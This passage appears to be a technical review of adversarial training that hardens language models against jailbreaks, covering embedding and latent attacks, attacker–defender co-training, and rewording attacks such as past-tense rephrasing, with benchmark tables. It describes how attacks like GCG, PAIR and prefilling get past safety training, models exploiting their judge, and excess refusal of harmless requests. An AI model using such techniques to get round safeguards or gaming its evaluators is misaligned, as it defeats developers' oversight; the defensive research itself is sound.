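$$\log p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid e(x)+\delta)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embeddings of the request, $\delta$ is the attack's change to them, $h$ is the harmful reply and $r$ is the refusal. Suppose the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.02 and the refusal 0.60. The loss is then −3.91 + 0.51 = −3.40. If the attack shifts these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.10, the loss rises to −0.92 + 2.30 = +1.39, and the model update has to lower it while the attack is still applied. Real replies contain many tokens and have much smaller probabilities, but the loss is calculated the same way.

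The first term can fall without limit, since cutting the harmful reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate the loss, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cut-off for each term, beyond which further improvement barely lowered the loss. For most models, the cut-off for the harmful reply was a log-probability of −5, or a probability of about 0.007 in this example.

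The training also used a retain set, a collection of ordinary conversations that helps preserve the model's normal behaviour. For every harmful request, the model trained on seven ordinary ones, using the usual loss to teach it to give the helpful answer.

A variant called CAPO drops the retain set and uses the original model as a reference, much as direct preference optimization does. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply. The loss is lowest at a fixed distance and rises beyond it, so training does not keep pushing the model to refuse more strongly.

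### How much cheaper is it?

A gradient predicts the effect of small changes in embeddings well, whereas GCG has to run the model on hundreds of candidate token swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 2,570 passes through the model for each attack in R2D2, which searches over tokens, and 20 for each continuous attack. Over a full training run, they counted about 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, about 708 times fewer. The paper's headline figure of 299 times fewer is for CAPO compared with R2D2.

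The saving in time and money is smaller than the saving in passes. The total for R2D2 is based on 32 attacks in each update, while Mazeika and colleagues described eight. A graphics processor can also test many token swaps at once, which a count of passes doesn't reflect. *MIXAT* (2025), which combines written and continuous attacks, estimates that hardening a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

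### Does the protection carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked five hardened models with real prompts, using 40 harmful requests. The success rates below are shares of those requests, before and after CAT:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100% → 100% |
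| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 | 97.5% → 95% |

GCG became much less effective on every model, although none had been trained on GCG prompts. PAIR, which uses ordinary language, still worked on most requests to Mistral, and it worked as often as before on Phi-3-mini. The paper's table labels the Zephyr row as CAPO, but its text attributes the PAIR result to CAT.

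The attacks were essential to this result. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but without changing any embeddings, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the full method. The precision of the attacks mattered less. A version that took one large step instead of ten small ones reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to continuous attacks and its resistance to GCG. The reported p-value implies only four data points, all versions of Gemma, so this is not strong evidence that one can stand in for the other.

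When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on how much an attack could change the embeddings, continuous attacks broke every hardened model they tested. Ordinary users can't change embeddings, but anyone who downloads an open model can.

### Changing deeper layers

Latent adversarial training changes the activations in a model's deeper layers. CAVGAN's generator also changes activations, but in latent adversarial training the target model itself learns to resist. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove the cause of a harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

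In their tests on Llama 3 8B, they changed the activations at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the change at each layer, and only for the tokens of the user's prompt. They chose these changes to make a harmful reply likely and a refusal unlikely. They combined these attacks with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training, and penalised the model for changing its predictions on harmless conversations.

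| Measure | Original model | Refusal training alone | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling came from refusal training alone, which needs no attacks. This differs from the Gemma control experiment, perhaps because Sheshadri and colleagues used different data and a different model. Adding attacks helped most clearly against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made slightly more successful. The true rates may be lower than those in the table, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the replies their judge counted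 as harmful were not harmful.

For Llama 2, they also tested embedding attacks alone, and adding latent attacks gave the best average protection. R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as their method but only about 36 times as many hours of processor time, which also suggests that counting passes exaggerates the saving.

The near-perfect score for answering harmless requests dropped in a harder test. *MIXAT* used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch over-refusal, to test a publicly released Llama 3 model hardened with latent training. The hardened model answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98% for the original model. In the paper's evaluation on harmful requests, PAIR succeeded against the hardened model 20% of the time.

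### Attacks that match no real prompt

Most changed embeddings don't correspond to any text. For the 7-billion-parameter models, CAT limited changes to between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding, which is probably too small to turn one token into another. If so, the original request is the only real prompt within the permitted changes. The min-max formula then provides no guarantee for any other prompt, and all protection against real attacks depends on the model generalising from examples that no attacker could send.

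The fall in GCG's success shows that models generalise in this way. *MIXAT* shows more clearly how far they do, because it compares written and continuous attacks separately and together. The written attacks reword harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies. In half of its training batches, MixAT, the combined method, rewords the requests and then changes their embeddings. In the other half, it changes the embeddings of requests that have not been reworded.

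The attack columns show the share of 40 harmful requests for which the attack worked on Zephyr 7B:

| Training | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Continuous attacks only (CAT) | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Written attacks only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94% |
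| Both, in separate batches | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both at once (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74% |

Training on continuous attacks alone left the model vulnerable to rewording, and training on reworded requests alone left it vulnerable to GCG and human-written jailbreaks. In both cases, an attacker who could try every attack would have succeeded on most requests. Combining the two kinds of training helped a great deal, even against PAIR, which was not part of the training. Changing the embeddings of reworded requests worked better than training on the two kinds of attack separately.

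With 40 requests, a rate of 15% means six failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. That is still far below the rates for either kind of training alone. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 90% to 25% on Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 15% on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 100% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B. The Llama 3 result is slightly above the 20% limit claimed in the abstract.

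Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, mainly because MixAT ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG prompts to the training mix cut the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 7.5% but raised the cost to about $80. The attacks also had to be updated as the model changed during training. When the researchers generated them all in advance on the original Llama 3, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests instead of 25%.

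Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same defence. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Zephyr after CAT, while *MIXAT* reported 42.5% on the publicly released version. *MIXAT* left out requests for copyrighted text. This may explain part of the difference, because small models often can't reproduce such text. *MIXAT*'s own comparison of training methods is more reliable because it used the same tests on every model.

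Covering more kinds of rewording is the obvious next step, and it is the aim of Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training.

### A theory of why it carries over

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extend the earlier analysis of short attacks to continuous ones. They use the same kind of simplified transformer, which predicts an answer from $N$ worked examples, but an embedding matrix now transforms each example first. Training changes the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$, but the test attack changes the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. The expected error under the worst such attack is at most

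$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Stronger attacks in training make the first term smaller. For example, with $\sigma_{\min}=1$, raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 increases that term's denominator from 2 to 17. Training against changes to the embeddings can therefore protect against changes to the input.

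Fu and Wang overstate their result when they say that this clearly explains why continuous training works. The second term doesn't shrink, so the formula doesn't guarantee an error near zero. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ may also change the singular values, and larger singular values could cancel some of the benefit. More importantly, the attacker in this model changes its input smoothly. Fu and Wang point out that a real token can also be written as a list of numbers, with a single one and the rest zeros, which the embedding matrix then transforms, but a real attacker has to jump from one such list to another. The proof connects two continuous spaces, so it doesn't explain why protection carries over from a continuous space to separate tokens.

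The formula also suggests an improvement. The bound is lower when the largest singular values are not too large and the smallest not too small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. They tested this version, ER-CAT, on six models with 100 harmful requests and five attempts per attack prompt. Usefulness is the rate at which another model preferred the answers to those of Davinci003:

| Model | Usefulness: original / CAT / ER-CAT | GCG success per attempt: CAT / ER-CAT | PAIR success per attempt: CAT / ER-CAT |
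|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% | 12.6% / 16.4% | 7.8% / 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% | 7.4% / 7.6% | 12.2% / 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% | 23.6% / 15.6% | 13.4% / 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% | 3.4% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% | 20.6% / 16.8% | 15.2% / 13.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% | 18.0% / 16.0% | 4.4% / 3.6% |

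ER-CAT left Vicuna much more useful than CAT did but protected it somewhat less. It protected Llama 2 better and left it nearly as useful. On Llama 3.1, it reduced usefulness by a further 16 points and improved protection only a little.

It is unclear how much the new penalty contributed. Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less protected, as happened with Vicuna. When they varied the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1 on two models, the results showed no consistent trend. Fu and Wang suggest that the training algorithm rescales the updates and hides the effect. Running CAT with a safety weight of 0.1 and no penalty would have been a simple check.

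The original CAT figures also show a worrying drop in Mistral's win rate against Davinci003, from 91% to 15.8%. This is a much larger drop than the MT-Bench scores in Xhonneux and colleagues' study would suggest.

### Refusing too much

Training on continuous attacks seems to cause particularly high over-refusal. In *MIXAT*, the four models answered 72% to 94% of XSTest's harmless requests when trained only on reworded requests, but 42% to 52% after CAT. Zephyr answered more of them after MixAT than after CAT, but the other three models answered only 40% to 47% after MixAT. *MIXAT* claims that its method offers the best balance between robustness and usefulness, but this is true mainly when usefulness is measured by multiple-choice exams.

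Even exam questions can reveal excessive refusals if they are formatted as user messages. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format, Zephyr hardened with CAT refused 217 of them, while the original model refused none.

*MIXAT* suggests scaling down the effect of the training afterwards, which takes little compute. A developer can do this because the training learns a separate set of corrections and leaves the original parameters unchanged. On Zephyr, using between half and all of the correction kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness.

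In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) create training attacks without a gradient search. They calculate the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, keep the parts that vary least from one pair to another, and subtract them from the activations for a harmful request. The altered activations resemble those for a harmless request, but the model learns to refuse the request. They also adjust the model's activations while it is in use.

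As a side effect, training makes the model refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, because it moves their activations from near those of other harmless requests towards those of harmful ones. To correct this, Yi and colleagues train a simple classifier at each layer to separate these lookalikes from plainly harmless requests. If the estimated probability that a request is a lookalike exceeds a small threshold, the system shifts the activations just far enough to bring the probability down to that threshold.

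In the 2025 preprint, Yi and colleagues tested the effect of this calibration on 130 lookalikes. The attack in the last column combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens:

| Model | Lookalikes refused by the original | After latent training | With calibration | Attack success without → with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% → 13.8% |
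| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% → 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0% → 0% |

Calibration reversed between 38% and 63% of the increase in refusals, but all three models still refused at least twice as many lookalikes as before. On Mistral, it also made the attack more than twice as successful. This risk is predictable because the classifier never learns what a truly harmful request looks like, so a harmful request that resembles a lookalike would get the same push towards "harmless". The large improvement on Llama 3 is harder to explain, since nothing in the calibration is designed to stop attacks.

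The journal abstract reports a smaller figure for Llama 3, with over-refusal falling from 29.2% under the best earlier method to 26.2%. That is a difference of four requests out of 130. The preprint's main results also give 26.2% for the calibrated model, which conflicts with the 36.2% in its calibration test.

Yi and colleagues included only 128 lookalikes among more than 10,000 training examples. Adding a few thousand more lookalikes to the retain set would be simpler than correcting the activations for every request, so researchers could try that first.

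## Does it help to train the attacker and the defender together?

Training the attacker and the defender together produces models that resist jailbreaks far better than the originals, but it is less clear that the attacker has to keep learning. Two studies also trained a defender against an attacker that didn't improve. In one, this defender was somewhat less robust than the one trained against a learning attacker. In the other, it was more robust but refused more harmless requests.

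The method is known as co-training, and its literature calls the target model the defender. One round goes like this:

1. A program picks a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. The attacker model rewrites the request to trick the defender.
3. The defender answers the rewritten prompt.
4. A judge scores the result, and training updates both models.

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. A model writes several outputs for the same input, and training compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

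$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. If one of eight attacks succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them. A defender whose replies are all equally safe also learns nothing, so each model needs an opponent that sometimes beats it.

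### How this differs from a GAN

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare their attacker and defender to a GAN's generator and discriminator, because one score counts in favour of one model and against the other. The resemblance is real, but the two methods reward different things:

| | GAN trained on old jailbreaks | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's opponent | A discriminator that guesses whether a prompt is real | The defender, which answers the prompt |
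| What earns the writer a reward | Resembling an old jailbreak | Making the defender fail |
| Data needed | A collection of jailbreaks | Plain requests and a judge |
| Usual starting point | A small network that has to learn to write | A fluent pretrained model |
| How feedback gets past the tokens | Rewards or blended tokens | Rewards or preferences between outputs |
| What the developer wants to keep | The generator | The defender |

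SeqGAN, like the attacker described here, learns from rewards, so neither has to send gradients through the text. Replacing SeqGAN's discriminator with a judge that scores the defender's replies would turn its generator into this kind of attacker.

Co-training also involves a judge, which normally stays fixed, so the attacker and defender can learn to exploit its mistakes over the whole run. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, keeps learning from the generator's latest output. When Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator, the student learned to exploit it.

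### Four designs

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use one model as both attacker and defender. Their system, Self-RedTeam, is a zero-sum game, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains on safety. Half the requests are harmless, and the attacker can win on these by making them look so suspicious that the defender refuses. The model reasons privately in each role before it writes. Sharing one model reduces the computation needed, and most runs took two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors.

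In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to using one model as both attacker and defender, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe as a defender. They also object to the zero-sum reward because it makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful.

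In AdvGame, the attacker earns its reward when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish helps neither side. AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Its judge picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one, and the models are trained on these choices with direct preference optimization. Runs were limited to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, so AdvGame can use far more compute than Self-RedTeam.

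*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models but keeps the zero-sum safety reward. Training alternates between the two models, with one frozen while the other trains. Llama 3.1 often refused to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' system, AdvGRPO, trains the attacker alone before training the two models together. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker gets separate scores for its own prompt and for the defender's reply. AdvGRPO normalizes each score before combining them, because otherwise the one that varies more could outweigh the other.

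### What would an equilibrium guarantee?

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every prompt. In their idealised game, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe one earns 0 or more, and a refusal earns 0. The attacker wants the average reward to be as low as possible. The proof is by contradiction:

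1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average reward to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well.
3. A defender that refused everything would get 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore do better by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

This argument works if the defender always gives the same reply to a prompt, but language models usually generate words by random sampling. Suppose safe answers earn 0.5, unsafe replies earn −1, and refusals earn 0. If the defender gives an unsafe reply one time in three, its average reward is ⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 1 = 0. This is no worse than refusing, so there is no contradiction.

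Wen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average, and use a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If a refusal is always available and never scores below zero, the best reply can't score below zero either.

This proof is valid, but it assumes most of what a developer is trying to achieve. The proof would hold without an attacker, since a defender that gives the best reply to every possible prompt is safe whoever is attacking. Similarly, the ideal defender doesn't depend on the attacker in Paulus and colleagues' analysis, where the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately. A real model has to generalise from the prompts it trains on, so it matters a great deal which ones the attacker finds.

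Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium, but this doesn't make the equilibrium perfectly safe. The game penalizes the defender for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, so its ideal strategy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to refuse or comply, and refusing earns one point more than complying. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal defender complies about once in 22,000 replies. That would be excellent in practice, but an attacker with enough attempts could still get through.

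All these arguments also depend on defining safety by the judge's scores. If the judge misses some kind of harm, training doesn't reward the attacker for finding it or penalize the defender for producing it, so neither model has an incentive to change.

Training the attacker and defender together may not reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee convergence, and Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models. Training the two in turns can also produce a cycle. If an attacker has two tricks and the defender forgets how to resist one while learning to resist the other, the attacker can keep switching between them.

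Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) worry in *DACE* about a "shallow equilibrium", in which the attacker repeats a few tricks and the defender learns to stop only those. Training scores can look good even when this happens. Liu and colleagues' defender became almost 100% harmless against its own attacker, which they take as a sign that training was heading for the safe equilibrium. Yet the five models they hardened each still failed on 21% to 54% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a standard test set.

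### Benchmark results

All four teams hardened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. The table shows the share of test prompts that got a harmful reply, before and after training. The Self-RedTeam figures are from Paulus and colleagues' tests of the published model:

| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 31.6% → 16.8% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
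| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 38.6% → 1.2% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 36.5% → 2.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8% → 8.1% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 23.7% → 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 23.7% → 1.7% |

The "before" figures differ for the same model because the teams used different judges and test settings. The Self-RedTeam and AdvGame rows come from one set of tests and the two AdvGRPO rows from another, so the figures are comparable only within each pair. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, Liu and colleagues found in their own tests that Self-RedTeam lowered the rate from 39.0% to 22.2%, but Wen and colleagues found almost no change when they tested the published model.

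AdvGame tied on HarmBench with the version of AdvGRPO that used the larger attacker, but did much better on WildJailbreak and DAN. Some of the WildJailbreak difference may come from the training data, since AdvGame used plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak itself, while AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from AdvBench. That wouldn't obviously explain the difference on DAN, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect was due to their attacker's narrow range of tricks.

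AdvGRPO's 7-billion-parameter defender was more robust after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size, by 10.5 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 1.7 on DAN. Chance could account for some of the WildJailbreak improvement, because results on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 5.4 points when Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full method three times in a separate experiment. The DAN improvement is well within the noise. The model trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (88.8% compared with 95.6%), so some of its robustness may come from greater caution.

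Attacks developed against the hardened models were more successful than the fixed test prompts. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, but GCG still worked on 25.3% of requests. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only against readable attacks. MAGIC reduced PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 25.3% under a different judge. It helped little against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages. At least one of ten strategies still worked on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% before training.

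MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, stayed within 0.2 points of the original for every method in the table. Conversational ability suffered more, with Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model dropping from 36.9% to 21.0% on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model. Adding ordinary training on the original model's own answers raised the score to 38.1%, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

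### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from training the attacker. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training an attacker only to write in the right format, with no reward for successful attacks. The resulting defender failed on 5.1% of HarmBench prompts, 16.6% of WildJailbreak prompts and 15.0% of DAN prompts. With an attacker rewarded for successful attacks, the rates were 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3%. The reward gave a useful gain on WildJailbreak and DAN, but over 80% of the improvement on each was possible without it.

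Other choices mattered more. Failures on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8% when the judge scored outputs one at a time instead of comparing two, and to 49.5% when training used outputs from the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions, which changes more smoothly.

Wen and colleagues' experiment gave a less favourable result for the learning attacker, at least on safety:

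| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, only plain requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Attacker without initial attack training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
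| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Full MAGIC had the highest rate of harmful replies of the four trained models, but it had the advantage of remaining useful. One plausible reason is that a better attacker also disguises harmless requests more convincingly, which teaches the defender not to refuse everything that looks odd. The model trained without an attacker answered almost all of XSTest's simple questions but refused half of WildJailbreak's elaborately worded harmless prompts.

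Liu and colleagues report a clearer benefit from self-play. With the extra conversation training, their 14-billion-parameter model failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 50.5% when they trained only the defender. They describe the defender-only training as using static attacks, but the prompts they list for it appear to be plain requests. If so, the experiment shows that having an attacker helps, but not that the attacker has to learn.

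Bullwinkel and colleagues tested three other parts of their method, with three runs for each version. The average failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's initial training, and to 30.4% without the separate normalization of scores. Both averages are uncertain, since the standard deviations were 16.9 and 14.9 points. Switching between the models after every step instead of every ten made little difference on this test.

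### Attackers that repeat themselves

Co-training can suffer from something like mode collapse in GANs. The attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two ways of making its wording less predictable, but one helped only slightly and the other left its dominant strategy unchanged.

Liu and colleagues found that attacks were more varied when the defender also learned. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks in self-play, where both were trained together. But Tava lists possible reasons for attacks to narrow to a few tactics whether or not the defender learns. Some attacks may succeed more often than others even against a fixed defender, and the training doesn't explicitly reward variety. A learning defender may therefore slow the narrowing without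 preventing it.

*DACE* directly rewards variety in strategy. It sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. A successful attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus, a failed one there earns half, and any attack that makes the collection less evenly spread earns none. The attacker labels its own strategy, so it could earn the bonus with a false label. Yu and colleagues try to limit this with initial training and a later check of the labels.

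Their system also keeps successful attacks and replays them, so that the defender doesn't forget old tricks. It estimates the danger of each attack as

$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

where $s$ counts its successes and $f$ its failures. A new attack with one success starts at 0.67. Ignoring the gradual discounting of old results, one refusal lowers this to 0.50 and a second to 0.40, which is below the threshold for removal. A single lucky refusal therefore doesn't remove a dangerous attack from training.

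*DARWIN* (2026) keeps a list of strategies instead of retraining an attacker, arguing that continual retraining is expensive and may make the attacker forget tricks that worked. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's attacker against several different defenders at once so that it would not overfit to one.

### Fooling the judge and refusing too much

Both models can earn rewards by exploiting the judge. When Paulus and colleagues used individual scores instead of comparisons, the training curves looked better, but the finished model was less safe and less useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues added simple rules for tricks that a judge might miss. The attacker gets no reward for a prompt that appears to answer the harmful request itself, and the defender gets none for switching to another alphabet when the request is in English.

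Liu and colleagues offer decent evidence that their improvements are not just an effect of the judge. Self-RedTeam reduced attack success even when other judges scored the replies, and training with a different judge improved most results further. But the choice of judge still has a large effect on the figures. After MAGIC training, the model gave harmful replies to 1.9% of plain HarmBench requests according to Wen and colleagues' training judge, and to 13.4% in another HarmBench test scored by GPT-4o. Self-RedTeam had a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%) despite being trained with a different judge from MAGIC's, so the gap doesn't prove that MAGIC exploited its judge.

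All four systems include harmless requests to discourage blanket refusal, with mixed success. AdvGame's Qwen defender answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, but its Llama 3.1 defender answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that AdvGRPO is better than AdvGame at answering XSTest's harmless requests, with scores of 93.6% to 95.6% compared with 81.2%. But before either team trained it, the Qwen model scored 82.4% in AdvGame's tests and 95.6% in theirs, so most of the difference existed before training.

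## Why do trained models still fail on simple rewordings?

Models trained to resist optimised attacks can still comply when someone rewords a harmful request, probably because their training covered too few ways of asking for the same thing. Training on a wider range of prompts helps, but how much it helps against the rewordings people actually write is less certain, because the main test of this approach used the same kind of generator for its training prompts and its hardest attacks.

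### A change of tense can be enough

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to rephrase 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. R2D2, a model trained on thousands of GCG attacks, complied with 23% of the requests in their original form and 98% after rewording, according to a GPT-4 judge. According to a second judge, the figures were 21% and 56%. The future tense worked about as well on R2D2, so the weakness was not specific to the past tense.

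Twenty tries would raise the success rate of almost any attack, but rewording raises it even with one try. On GPT-4o, a single reworded attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 1% for the original wording.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion closed this gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. When the refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, and the model refused only 6% of the borderline ones. A developer can fix a gap like this fairly easily once someone has found it, but nobody can list all the others in advance.

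The evidence on translation is more mixed. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which translating a request into a language with little training data got past a model's safety training, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over between languages. Both could be right if refusal training carries over well to common languages but badly to those with little training data.

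### Two ways for training to fall short

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing two averages. Both use the robust loss, $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$, which is the inner half of the min-max formula. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a harmful reply to it, and the loss is high when the model is likely to give that reply. The empirical robust risk is the average robust loss over the $n$ examples in the training set. The population robust risk is the average over the whole distribution $q$ of prompts and harmful replies in natural language:

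$$R_{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\qquad R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Developers want low population risk but can only train on empirical risk. Training can fail if it searches too weakly around each prompt, which makes the robust loss look lower than it is. It can also fail if it covers too few prompts, because even a perfect search around those won't find the rest. Continuous attacks mainly address the weak search.

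Suppose that 95% of the prompts people might write resemble the training set, and a hardened model fails on 1% of these. The other 5% use wordings absent from the training set, and the model fails on 90% of them. A test on familiar wordings would give a failure rate of 1%, but the population risk, which is the average failure rate over all prompts, is 5.45%. An attacker who tried 50 prompts at random from the full range would succeed about 94% of the time, compared with about 40% if the rate really were 1%. A real attacker would not choose prompts at random, so even the population risk does not measure how often they would succeed.

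*CHASE* (2026) provides some separate evidence that coverage matters. Training on attacks found by a reinforcement-learning attacker lowered attack success by 43.2% on average, compared with 28.6% for the same training with prompts from PAIR. The gap was widest for the attacks least like PAIR.

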